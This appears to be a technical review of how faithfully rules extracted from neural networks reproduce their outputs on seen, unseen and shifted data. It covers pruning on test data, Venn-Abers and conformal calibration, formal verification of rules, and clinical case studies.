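| | Census income | Contraception | Nursery | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, full list | 12,802 | 2,064 | 280 | 182 |
| Rules, short list | 553 | 134 | 242 | 163 |
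| Accuracy, full list and network | 85.4% | 64.7% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy, short list | 85.1% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Similarity, short list | 99.2% | 95.9% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Similarity on the network's mistakes, short list | 98.2% | 93.3% | 53.1% | 53.8% |

The short list still matches the network perfectly on the training data because the deleted rules never fired there. It loses similarity only on test inputs that a deleted rule covered and no remaining rule covers.

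The number of deleted rules is a poor predictor of how much similarity falls. The census list lost 12,249 rules and 0.8 points of similarity, while the Cars list lost 19 rules and 5.5 points. One likely reason is that the Cars data contain each of the 1,728 possible combinations of features exactly once, so every test car differs from all the training cars. The census records, whose numeric values are sorted into three bins, repeat combinations much more often.

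The figures for Cars are consistent with a test set of 346 cars, a fifth of the data. The short list disagrees with the network on 19 of them. The network was right about 13 of those and wrong about six, so the short list gets seven fewer right, which explains the two-point fall in accuracy. On the contraception data, the two disagree on 4.1% of the women in the test set, and the network was right in only about 41% of those cases. Deleting the rules therefore raised accuracy from 64.7% to 65.4%. The deleted rules cover parts of the input space where the network had no training examples, so its output there may have been little better than a guess.

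Lal and Mithal conclude that users can safely prune the lists to make them easier to read. That seems fair for the census data. On Cars, however, the pruned list reproduces only about half of the network's mistakes, which are the cases a developer would most want to trace. The sample is small (53.8% is consistent with seven mistakes out of 13), but the share is about the same on the nursery data. Showing people the pruned list but applying the full one would be safer.

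Some of the deletions result from how the method writes its rules. To save computation, it makes every rule test the first feature, then the second, and so on. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that this splits broad rules into several narrow ones. A narrow rule is more likely to have no support.

A rule can also go unused on new data without being superfluous. In Obregon's experiment, 38.6% of the rules that RuleCOSI+ extracted from random forests did not decide the prediction for any held-out input. Most of these rules matched at least one held-out input, but a rule higher in the list always matched it first, so deleting the higher rule would bring them into use.

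### A method scored on seen and unseen data

Qiu and colleagues report all three measures for PBRE on both seen and unseen data, so their results might show how much performance rules lose on new inputs. PBRE treats the network as a black box and works in four steps:

1. It feeds a seen input to the network and records the input and output as an "instance rule", which applies to that input only.
2. It merges instance rules that have the same conclusion and close or overlapping values. Each merged rule stores the smallest, largest and average value of each feature, and how often its conclusion occurred.
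3. It compares the merged rules for each conclusion, feature by feature, and joins those whose ranges overlap.
4. It deletes features that the rules do not seem to need.

When several rules fire on an input, PBRE compares the input with the average values stored in each rule. It gives more weight to features that correlate strongly with the label and uses the rule that correlates best with the input. If the rules are nearly tied, it uses the one whose conclusion occurred most often.

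Qiu and colleagues compared PBRE with RxNCM, one of the five methods in Vilone and Longo's study, on six data sets. RxNCM removes the network's less important input features, builds rules from the smallest and largest values of the remaining ones, and then adjusts the rules. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, applies the formula for gaps as if all the inputs were seen data, each rule had an equal share of them, and no feature had been deleted.

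| Data set | Inputs | Features | Classes | Coverage predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 3 | 85% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 2 | 81% |
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 2 | 32% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 9 | 2 | 96% |
| Ionosphere | 350 | 34 | 2 | 68% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 5 | 65% |

With one rule per class, both methods covered all the seen inputs and almost all the unseen ones. PBRE's rules generally had higher accuracy and similarity than RxNCM's on both seen and unseen data. PBRE scored somewhat higher on seen data than on unseen data, as one would expect, while RxNCM scored higher on unseen data.

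Coverage for sonar is far higher than the formula predicts. Some of the difference is probably because features are correlated and because the fourth step deletes features, so a new input has fewer ranges to fall outside. The formula also underestimates coverage for features that take only a few whole-number values, because a new value equal to the smallest or largest seen value still counts as inside the range.

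Printed rules can have high coverage without determining the answer. If a single rule spans all the seen inputs of a class, its ranges probably overlap with those of other classes, and many inputs will meet the conditions of two or more rules. The label then depends on the comparison with the stored averages, which a reader cannot work out from the ranges alone.

### The smart-home test

Qiu and colleagues also tested PBRE on networks that control the lighting in a simulated home. The networks learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for good results). Each chose a lamp level and whether to close, half open or fully open a curtain. Indoor light was the lamp's light plus the outdoor light that the curtain let in. The resident was absent, working, watching a film or asleep, and wanted a particular range of light in each state, such as 250 to 350 lux for working. Outdoor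 light changed every five minutes, rising to about 600 lux at noon and then falling.

The network had three versions. The first received only the resident's state, the second also received the outdoor light level, and the third received both and also had to save electricity. For all three, the rules were at least as accurate as the network. They covered all the seen inputs and almost all the unseen ones, and their similarity to the network was almost as high on unseen data as on seen.

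These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The first network has only four possible inputs, one for each state of the resident. Any reasonable sample of seen data contains all four, so the "unseen" data only repeat them. The second network always closed the curtain and relied on the lamp, so outdoor light made no difference. Each of its four rules covers 0 to 605 lux, nearly the full range the simulation can produce, so almost no new input could fall outside them.

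Only the third network tests whether the rules extend to new inputs, because its output depends on the amount of light outside. The gap between 243.28 and 246 lux also occurs with this network. One of its rules for a working resident turns the lamp off and fully opens the curtain when outdoor light is between 246 and 357 lux. Indoor light then equals outdoor light, but the resident wants 250 to 350 lux, so the room is slightly too dark at the bottom of the range and slightly too bright at the top. PBRE takes the ends of each range from seen inputs for which the network chose that action, so the network must have made these mistakes itself. Copying them raises the rule's similarity to the network but lowers its accuracy.

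### When pruning uses the unseen data

PBRE's fourth step undermines the "unseen" scores because it uses the "unseen" data to choose which features stay in the rules. Starting with the feature least correlated with the label, PBRE removes each feature in turn from all the rules and measures their accuracy on that data. If accuracy does not fall below the best so far, the feature stays out. In a second pass, PBRE tries putting each deleted feature back, and keeps it if accuracy stays the same or improves.

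Qiu and colleagues define the unseen data as samples from which they extract no rules. The samples still fit this definition, but the method uses them to choose which conditions the rules contain, so they are no longer unseen. With 60 features, as in the sonar data, the method can use them up to 120 times.

The flaw matters mainly because the published scores appear to come from the same inputs. In an appendix, the researchers describe extracting the rules from the seen data, then applying them to both the seen and the unseen data to calculate the scores. Neither the appendix nor the pruning algorithm mentions a third sample.

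Choosing among whole rule sets creates the same selection problem. Suppose ten versions of a rule set are all 80% accurate in the population and make unrelated mistakes. On a sample of 100 inputs, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average, and on 1,000 inputs about 82%. Versions that differ by one feature share most of their mistakes, so PBRE's scores are probably inflated by less than in this example. The inflation could still matter on the smaller data sets, such as Iris or sonar.

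Pruning can also inflate coverage. An input on which no rule fires cannot count as correct during pruning. If an "unseen" input lies outside a rule's range for some feature, deleting that feature from the rule may make the rule cover the input and raise the score. PBRE therefore tends to close the gaps that these particular inputs fall into. New inputs would fall into other gaps, so coverage measured on them would probably be lower than "almost all".

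Pruning is meant to remove the parts of a model that reflect only random variation in the data. Jensen (1997) calls these parts unnecessary structure in *Adjusting for Multiple Testing in Decision Tree Pruning*. But pruning rules on the test inputs can fit them to random variation in those inputs.

RxNCM has the same flaw. According to Qiu and colleagues, it removes conditions and adjusts overlapping ranges whenever this increases accuracy on the test data. That may be why it scores higher on unseen data than on seen data, as would be expected of a method that makes its final adjustments on the test data. The result could also be chance, since one sample may contain easier cases than the other. Qiu and colleagues credit PBRE's good results on unseen data to its second pass, which restores useful features. The second pass may well help, but it also chooses what to restore by the score on the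 unseen data.

Both methods adjust their rules on the test data, which distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts their scores. PBRE also leads on the seen data, where neither method had the advantage of this adjustment. But these results can't show how much each method gained from it, or how much either would lose on new inputs.

### A third data set

The remedy is to divide the data into three parts. The first is for extracting the rules, the second for pruning them and choosing between versions, and the third for measuring accuracy, similarity and coverage once the rules are final. If someone changes the rules after seeing the results on the third part, that part has served as pruning data, and the next measurement needs new inputs.

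Obregon used such a division to test another way of correcting the probabilities attached to rules, with 60% of each data set used to build the ensemble and the rules, 20% to adjust the probabilities, and 20% to test them. The adjustment never changed a rule's label, but it cut log-loss, the average penalty for misplaced confidence, from 1.14 to 0.29 for RuleCOSI+ rules from random forests. Since the test inputs were not used in the adjustment, the improvement cannot come from fitting the probabilities to them.

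When data are scarce, a held-back third part gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. A fifth of the 303 heart patients, for example, is about 61 people. If the rules classify 80% of them correctly, the standard error is roughly five percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be 75% or 85%. Holding back this part also shrinks the others, which leaves the rules with less support and wider gaps.

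Nested cross-validation uses the data more fully. In the main experiment, Obregon divided each data set into five parts and held out each part in turn. Obregon split the other four parts three ways to choose the settings, then tested the final rules on the held-out part. Repeating this procedure three times gave 15 scores per data set. Each round produces a different rule set, so the average score describes how well the method tends to work. To find out how well one particular rule set works, a hospital still needs to test it on patients whose data were not used to produce it.

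## Estimating similarity on new inputs

When finished rules are tested on inputs that were not used to train the network or extract the rules, the margin of error in their measured similarity to the network depends mainly on the number of inputs.

### How many inputs a test needs

The calculation that gave lower bounds on purity for rules with perfect records also works for similarity. If the rules and the network disagree on 1% of the population, the chance that they agree on 300 new inputs in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A tester who sees no disagreement on 300 inputs can say with 95% confidence that similarity is above 99%. In general, n agreements in a row put the share of disagreements below about 3/n at the same confidence, so 1,000 agreements put similarity above 99.7%.

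The bound is more reliable here than for purity on seen data, because nobody chose the rules based on their results on these inputs. One disagreement among the 300 inputs lowers the bound to about 98.4%.

Most rule sets disagree with their network more often than that, and the tester wants an estimate with a margin on both sides. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that an average of n independent observations is far from the true value. For similarity it gives:

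P(observed similarity is off by t or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln(40)/(2t²), or about 1.84/t². A margin of three percentage points requires 1.84/0.0009, or about 2,050 inputs. A margin of one point requires nine times as many, about 18,400.

Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true similarity is, so it overstates the margin of error when similarity is high. At 90% similarity, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of three points with about 385 inputs and 1.3 points with 2,050. The larger number is a safe choice when the similarity isn't known before the test.

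An input counts towards these totals only if it is used to calculate the figure. If the rules cover 80% of inputs, estimating covered similarity to within three points takes about 2,560 fresh inputs, because the uncovered fifth don't count. To test a single rule that fires on 2% of inputs, it takes about 15,000 fresh inputs to find 300 on which the rule fires.

A test of similarity needs no true labels, because the network can label any input. A hospital can use the records of 2,050 recent patients whose diagnoses are still unknown. To estimate accuracy to within the same margin, it would need 2,050 confirmed diagnoses. Estimating coverage requires neither true labels nor the network's outputs, since it only involves checking whether a rule fires.

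### A guarantee without fresh inputs

With enough seen inputs, even agreement on seen data can guarantee similarity on new inputs. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, use a framework from learning theory called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The basic argument is short:

1. Take one tree whose similarity is below 1 − ε. The chance that it matches the network on all m seen inputs is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm).
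2. If the method could have produced any of H different trees, the chance that at least one such poor tree matches on all m inputs is at most H × e^(−εm).
3. To keep this chance below δ, m must be at least ln(H/δ)/ε.

Ozaki and colleagues applied this to four language models that fill in "she" or "he" at the start of sentences about a person's birth period, place and occupation. They calculated that if a tree with three tests matched the model on all of 132 sentences, that would guarantee a similarity of 80% with 90% confidence. So many sentences are needed because the tree is chosen after seeing them. A tree chosen beforehand would only have to match the model on all of 11 fresh sentences to support the same claim.

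In practice, small trees did not match the models on every seen sentence. Trees needed 18 tests to do this for all four models, which raised the required sample to 329. The paper also gives sample sizes for trees that disagree with the model on up to k seen inputs. But the proof omits the factor for the number of ways those disagreements can be spread over the sample, so some of these sizes are too small.

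Having the model label every possible sentence would have given the exact similarity without sampling. Five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations make only 360 sentences, fewer than the 479, counting repetitions, in the paper's largest sample.

### Seen and unseen similarity on 25 data sets

Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, measured how much higher the similarity between extracted rules and their neural networks is on seen inputs than on new ones. They used 25 two-class data sets of 155 to 2,109 inputs each. For each data set, they trained a network, had it label its own training inputs, and fitted a decision tree to those labels. Every leaf (the end of a branch) had to contain at least five seen inputs. They divided the data into ten parts, held out each part in turn, and repeated this ten times with different divisions, so each result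 is an average over 100 trees.

On held-out inputs, the trees matched the network 88.3% of the time on average. Their accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 80.6% for the networks.

Each leaf's purity on the seen inputs, measured against the network's labels, also estimates its similarity. These estimates were six percentage points too high on average. The table shows the average and two extreme cases, sonar (telling metal objects from rocks by their echoes) and haberman (survival after breast cancer surgery). The last four rows can be calculated from the similarity and the two accuracies.

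| | Sonar | Haberman | Average of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity estimated from seen data | 90.8% | 98.9% | 94.3% |
| Similarity on held-out data | 71.5% | 98.1% | 88.3% |
| Network accuracy | 84.1% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| Rule accuracy | 71.7% | 71.4% | 77.9% |
| Both right | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Only network right | 20% | 1% | 7% |
| Only rules right | 8% | 1% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 28% | 15% |

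On sonar, the rules matched the network on 90.8% of seen inputs but only 71.5% of new ones. With 60 features and only 208 inputs, a tree can easily find splits that fit the seen inputs by luck. When the rules and the network disagree on new inputs, the network is right about 72% of the time. The rules repeat only about half of the network's mistakes. A classifier with the same accuracy as the rules but no connection to the network would match it on about 65% of inputs, so the 71.5% is weak evidence that the rules describe the network at all.

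Haberman has three features, and its trees were the smallest in the study. The similarity estimate from seen data was less than one point too high. But the network probably gave nearly every patient the same label, which would leave the trees little to copy. Always predicting survival would be right for 225 of the 306 patients, or 73.5%, slightly better than the network.

### An interval for each leaf

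Johansson and colleagues correct the estimates with a technique called Venn-Abers calibration. It takes the tree as given and uses held-out inputs to work out how often the network really agrees with each leaf:

1. Hold back a calibration set that neither the network nor the tree learns from. In this study it was a third of the training data. Have the network label it.
2. Give every input a score, which is the share of seen inputs in its leaf that the network labelled 1.
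3. Add the new input to the calibration set as if the network had labelled it 0. Fit a curve that predicts the label from the score and never falls as the score rises (an isotonic regression). Its value for the new input is p₀.
4. Do the same with the label 1 to get p₁. The interval from p₀ to p₁ estimates the probability that the network outputs 1.

All inputs in a leaf have the same score, so they share one interval. For a leaf that predicts 0, subtracting both ends from 1 gives the interval for similarity.

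With a tree, the curve is easy to fit by hand. List the leaves by score and calculate the share of 1s among the calibration inputs in each. Wherever a leaf with a higher score has a lower share than its neighbour, pool the two and use their joint share. Suppose a tree that sorts patients has three leaves:

| Leaf | Share "at risk" among seen inputs | Calibration inputs | Of these, "at risk" according to the network |
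|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30 | 3 |
| B | 85% | 10 | 8 |
| C | 100% | 20 | 15 |

A new patient falls into leaf C. If the network's label were "not at risk", leaf C would have 15 "at risk" labels out of 21, or 71%. That is below leaf B's 80%, so the two leaves are pooled, and p₀ is 23/31, or 74.2%. If the label were "at risk", leaf C would have 16 out of 21, or 76%. This is still below 80%, so the leaves are pooled again, and p₁ is 24/31, or 77.4%. The rule for leaf C matched the network on every seen input, but its estimated similarity on new ones is 74% to 77%.

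*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) introduced the method and proved that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated. For example, among all cases in which that probability is 75%, the label is 1 in 75% of them. The proof relies on symmetry, because once the new input has its real label, nothing distinguishes it from the calibration inputs, and the fitted curve gives every group of inputs the share of 1s in that group. The calibrated probability is p₀ if the label turns out to be 0 and p₁ if it turns out to be 1, so we can't know which one is calibrated before we know the label. This matters little when the two are close. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the interval between them shrinks towards a single point as the sample grows.

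The original method also retrains the underlying model twice for every new input. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) introduced a faster version that uses a separate calibration set, so it only has to refit the curve.

The Venn-Abers interval shows how much one extra label could change the estimate, not how much a different calibration set could, so it is not a 95% confidence interval. In the example, the pooled leaves had 23 "at risk" labels among 30 calibration inputs. The Venn-Abers interval is three points wide, while an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 58% to 90%. The guarantee holds on average over many calibration sets and new inputs, and the estimate for any one leaf can be well off.

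### What calibration achieved and what it cost

To measure calibration error, Johansson and colleagues sorted the held-out inputs into five groups by estimated similarity. They then averaged the gap between estimated and actual similarity across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. Calibration cut this error from 0.064 to 0.018 on average, and from 0.193 to 0.032 on sonar. It increased the error slightly on three data sets, including haberman, where the estimates were already good. The estimates had been six points too high on average, and calibration left them 0.7 points too low.

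The paper also reports improvements in log loss and Brier loss on all 25 data sets, but its figures for the uncalibrated trees cannot be right. Brier loss is the average squared gap between the estimated probability of a 1 and the network's actual label. When the tree and the network agree, the gap is at most 0.5 and its square at most 0.25. The haberman tree has 98.1% similarity, so its Brier loss cannot be above about 0.26, but the paper gives 0.951. Perhaps the calculation used the probability of the wrong label. The calibration errors do not have this problem.

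The average interval ran from 86.5% to 90.5%, and actual similarity was 88.2%. For every data set, actual similarity fell between the average lower and upper ends. This is reassuring, but it is little evidence that the intervals are right for individual leaves. Vovk and Petej point out that a method can ignore the inputs, give every case an estimate close to the overall share, and still be calibrated. Such a method would probably pass this check too, but it couldn't be used to decide which rules to trust.

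Calibration makes the similarity estimates more accurate, but it doesn't make the rules more similar to the networks. The calibrated trees had a similarity of 88.2%, compared with 88.3% for the uncalibrated trees. Holding back a third of the training data lowered the networks' average accuracy from 80.6% to 79.9%, a small but statistically significant loss. The loss was larger on some small data sets, such as sonar, where accuracy fell from 84.1% to 81.6%. The trees lost almost no accuracy and became about 30% smaller, because there were fewer seen inputs to split.

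Much of this drawback can be avoided if unlabelled inputs are available. The calibration labels come from the network, so a hospital could calibrate on recent patients without diagnoses and keep all its diagnosed cases for training. These patients must not have been used to train the network or extract the rules, because a network may behave differently on its training inputs. They must also come from the same population as the patients the rules will be used on, since the guarantee assumes that all the inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

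### Three rules about an enzyme

Johansson and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that predicts whether a molecule inhibits CYP2C19, an enzyme that helps the body break down drugs. Inhibiting it can let other drugs build up to harmful levels. The data cover 12,665 molecules, each described by ten features that chemists know. The network has five hidden layers and 91,456 parameters. Its accuracy was 76.4%, and that of the extracted tree 71.8%. Three of the rules, with their intervals for similarity, are:

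- IF LogP ≤ 1.2, THEN no inhibition (0.961 to 1.0)
- IF LogP > 4.1 AND FractionCSP3 ≤ 0.34 AND there are at most 6 aromatic rings AND at most 3 rings AND at least 5 rotatable bonds, THEN inhibition (0.929 to 0.995)
- IF LogP > 2.5 AND FractionCSP3 is above 0.47 and at most 0.56, THEN undecided (0.451 to 0.656)

LogP is higher for molecules that dissolve more readily in fat than in water, and FractionCSP3 is the share of carbon atoms with only single bonds. A chemist can compare the first two rules with what is known about the enzyme and judge whether the network behaves sensibly. The third rule covers a region where the tree captures no clear pattern in the network's outputs. The network may still be accurate there, but this tree cannot explain its outputs. A single similarity score for the whole tree would not have distinguished these regions.

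The intervals describe what the network will predict, not whether a molecule actually inhibits the enzyme. The first interval, from 0.961 to 1, means that the network will almost always predict "no inhibition" for such molecules, but the network is wrong about nearly a quarter of molecules overall. About 25 calibration molecules would produce this interval if the network agreed with the rule on all of them. By the calculation for a run of agreements, 25 out of 25 shows with 95% confidence only that the similarity is at least about 89%.

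*Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2022) applies the same family of methods to single rules that explain individual predictions. It compares rules from Anchors, a widely used tool, with rules from a search for frequent combinations of features. The rules from the search had narrower intervals that were closer to 0 or 1.

### Choosing the level of similarity in advance

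In conformal prediction, the user first chooses a level, such as 95%, and the method then gives each input a set of labels that contains the network's label at least that often. When a rule is unreliable, the method produces larger sets to keep the error rate from rising.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the standard method. It uses a score that is high when a label looks unlikely for an input. For a tree, this could be 1 minus the label's share of the seen inputs in the input's leaf. With 99 calibration inputs and a level of 95%, one calculates the score of the network's label for each input and takes the 95th smallest score as the threshold. A new input then gets every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

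Suppose the threshold is 0.65. In a leaf where the network labelled 90% of seen inputs "at risk", that label scores 0.10 and the other scores 0.90. Only "at risk" is output, because 0.90 is above the threshold. In a leaf with a 60–40 split, the labels score 0.40 and 0.60, so both are output. This output is sure to contain the network's label but doesn't show which one it is. The guarantee is therefore more useful when a larger share of inputs get a single label.

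In *Rule Extraction with Guaranteed Fidelity* (2014), Johansson, König and colleagues applied this approach to rule extraction. Users can limit either how often the rules disagree with the network or how often they get the true labels wrong, and all three versions tested stayed within the chosen limit on 27 data sets. Boström, one of the researchers, gives the example of a rule about molecules that concludes "good or medium solubility". *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) applies the idea to images, and lets the user set how reliably an explanation must reproduce the classifier's prediction.

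The guarantee is an average over all inputs, and Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that it can fail for a selected group. If the network labels 10% of patients "at risk", the sets could contain the network's label for only 59% of those patients and 99% of the others, and still reach 95% overall. One remedy is to select calibration cases by the same criterion as the new ones. Another, which Boström describes for decision trees, is to calibrate each leaf separately. This gives each rule its own guarantee but leaves fewer calibration inputs for each.

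### Checking a rule on every input

No sample can show that a rule always holds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes agreement on a finite set of inputs from equivalence on every possible input. If the model being explained is itself a decision tree, a computer can test equivalence quickly by comparing the leaves. For neural networks, Wurm showed that checking rules is co-NP-complete.

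Wurm considers networks with ReLU units, which turn negative sums into zero. In these networks, every false rule has a short disproof that a computer can verify quickly. The disproof lists which units are on and which are off for some counterexample, and which conditions that counterexample meets. Once these are fixed, the network's outputs are weighted sums of its inputs plus constants, and a standard algorithm can check whether any input fits the list. Finding the right list is hard because a network with only 30 units has about a billion on–off patterns.

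Checking rules is also at least as hard as every other problem of this type. Wurm shows this with 3SAT, the logical puzzle of deciding whether a set of statements such as "x1 or x2 or not x3" can all be true together. For any such puzzle, one can quickly build a network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. The rule "IF all inputs are between 0 and 1, THEN the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when there is no solution. A program that could check every rule quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

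This rules out a method that is fast for all networks and rules, but many cases may still be easy. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that extracts rules about a network's inner units and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that none exists. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, the solver took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 with 4,332 supporting training images. For a rule for the digit 2, with 917 supporting images, it could prove only that the network would never output 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. It ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole attempt took 20 minutes.

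The successful proof covers only images whose pixels and unit values stay within the ranges found among the supporting images, not every image that meets the rule's conditions. The proven rule also tests a layer of ten units, apparently the ones whose values the network compares to choose among the ten digits, so it nearly restates the network's answer. The rule for 2 tests an earlier layer, which makes it more informative and harder to prove. When a proof fails, the tool tries again on a smaller region, if necessary down to a single image, where the result is certain but useless as a general rule.

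Wurm also proves that no finite set of ordinary rules can determine a ReLU network's exact numerical output everywhere, unless the network always gives the same output. There is always some small region where the output could change slightly without breaking any rule. Labels are easier to match because many different numerical outputs lead to the same label. That is why the full rule lists for networks with categorical features could match the networks' labels on every input.

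A proof that a rule matches the network holds for every input in the region the proof covers, including inputs that rarely or never occur in practice. A similarity score measures how often the two match on real inputs, so a refuted rule can still score 99.9% if its counterexamples rarely or never occur among them.

Proof and testing can be combined. Suppose proved rules determine the answer for 60% of a hospital's patients, and the hospital tests the other rules on new patients from the remaining 40%. If the tested rules match the network on 90% of these patients, give or take three points, total similarity is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 96%. The margin shrinks to 1.2 points because the proved rules cannot disagree with the network, so the uncertainty applies only to the other 40% of patients.

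## Inputs from a different population

The methods for estimating similarity on new inputs assume that those inputs come from the same population as the test inputs. That assumption fails when a hospital takes over rules from a hospital elsewhere, or goes on using its own for ten years. A change of population can move coverage, similarity and accuracy separately:

| What changes | Coverage | Similarity | Accuracy |
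|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs occur, and how often | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Which true label goes with an input | Stays the same | Stays the same | Can change |

The second row is exact, because neither coverage nor similarity depends on the true labels.

How a change in inputs affects coverage depends on the form of the rules. A rule whose ranges end at the smallest and largest values in the original data does not fire on values outside them. The rule "IF age is above 60 AND systolic blood pressure is above 150, THEN at risk" has no upper limits, so it can fire on a 95-year-old patient even if no patient in the original data was over 80. It would probably fire more often in a hospital with older patients, and coverage could rise.

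Similarity can fall sharply in a new population even when every rule still fires. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give an example with two perfectly correlated features, x1 and x2, so that whenever one is positive the other is too. The true label depends on x1. The network tests x2 and the extracted rules test x1, and similarity is 100%. If the two features are unrelated in a new population and each is positive half the time, similarity falls to 50%. The rules are still right about every input because they happen to test x1, but the network is right about only half.

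Rules that match the network on every possible input have 100% similarity in any population. This is true of the full lists that Lal and Mithal extracted, but their shortened lists can be less similar to the network in a different population, because inputs that need a deleted rule may be more common there.

### How much similarity falls

Lakkaraju and colleagues measured the loss on records of defendants released on bail in two states, students in two school districts and patients in two counties. They extracted rules from a five-layer network using records from one state, district or county and applied them to the other. MUSE, an earlier method, chooses rules that match the network on the seen inputs. Their method, ROPE, also makes several slightly altered copies of each seen input and counts a rule as wrong on that input if the network gives any of the copies a different label.

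| | MUSE, seen group | MUSE, other group | ROPE, seen group | ROPE, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 75% | 59% | 64% | 61% |
| School | 66% | 51% | 65% | 63% |
| Health | 79% | 61% | 73% | 69% |

On the second school district, the MUSE rules matched the network about as often as random guessing would. The change of population accounts for only part of the loss, because the first figure in each pair is for seen inputs, and rules usually lose some similarity on new inputs from the same population too. A third figure, for unseen inputs from the first population, would have separated the two effects. But on all three data sets, ROPE's single rule sets had lower similarity than MUSE's on the first population and higher similarity on the second, which is good evidence that testing rules on altered inputs helps.

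Other kinds of simplified models have the same weakness. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to close brackets correctly, then compressed the internal vectors that determine which earlier brackets influence a prediction. With four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but it often made mistakes on new patterns, where the original stayed almost perfect. A different simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

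### Clinical rules tested on extreme patients

The most detailed results on how rules and networks perform on a different population come from Kodavanti and colleagues, who used data on breast tumours, heart disease and diabetes. They trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, then evolved rules to match the network. They measured accuracy on other patients from the middle and on patients with extreme values (the tails). For comparison, they used the same search to evolve rules from the true labels without a network, a method known as EVOTER.

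Each accuracy below is an average of ten runs. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the highest similarity on the tails possible given the two accuracies.

| Data and split | Network, middle | Rules, middle | Network, tails | Rules, tails | EVOTER, tails | Highest possible similarity, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, 80% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 90.9% | 89.2% | 85.0% |
| Breast, 90% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 88.7% | 93.8% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
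| Breast, 95% | 92.5% | 89.9% | 98.7% | 93.3% | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| Heart, 80% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 84.2% | 94.8% |
| Heart, 90% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Heart, 95% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 71.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| Diabetes, 80% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 67.9% | 99.2% |
| Diabetes, 90% | 72.6% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 99.1% |
| Diabetes, 95% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 70.5% | 99.1% |

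The network is more accurate than the rules in eight of the nine comparisons on the middle, but less accurate in seven of the nine on the tails. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network has enough parameters to fit the peculiarities of its training data, while the rules capture general principles. The rules may also do better on the tails because a threshold such as "above 150" gives the same result for 250 as for 160, whereas in a network one extreme value can outweigh all the others.

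On the breast and heart data, EVOTER beats the network on the tails in five of six cases, even though it learned nothing from the network. Much of the rules' advantage on these data therefore seems to come from the rule format itself. The network also contributes something, since the rules evolved to match it beat EVOTER on eight of the nine tails.

The paper doesn't report how many patients are in the tails, and it describes the split in two ways, one of which defines the tails as the remaining 20%, 10% or 5% of the data. The breast data contain 569 patients, so by that definition the smallest tail would have about 28. The network's lead on that tail, 98.7% to 93.3%, would then amount to one or two patients. Averaging ten runs doesn't help much if all ten use the same patients.

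In the other description, a patient belongs to the middle only if every continuous measurement does. With five independent measurements, taking the middle 80% of each would leave 0.8⁵, or about a third of patients. The breast data have 30 measurements, and a caption mentions "limited data" in the middle. If this description is right, the network at the 80% split was trained on few patients, which could explain its 75.9% accuracy on the tails just as well as a weakness with extreme values could. Accuracy on the tails rises as the middle widens in the breast data, but falls from 77.7% to 71.9% in the heart data, so a shortage of training patients can't explain all the results.

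### Better decisions or a poorer description

The paper also omits similarity and coverage, even though the search scores every candidate by its similarity to the network. On the heart tails at the 95% split, the network misclassifies 28.1% of patients and the rules misclassify 14.3%. The two must therefore disagree on at least 13.8% of patients (the difference) and at most 42.4% (the sum), which puts similarity between 57.6% and 86.2%. The rules repeat at most about half of the network's mistakes.

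This is good news for a hospital that wants to replace the network, because the rules are readable, lose little accuracy on ordinary heart patients and do far better on extreme ones.

If a hospital kept the network and used the rules to explain it, a cardiologist who relied on the rules to predict the network's output would be wrong about at least one in seven of the extreme patients. Anyone who used the rules to audit the network could conclude that it classifies these patients well, when it misclassifies more than a quarter of them. Zhou distinguishes using a network to obtain rules from using rules to understand a network, and the published results support the first use much better than the second.

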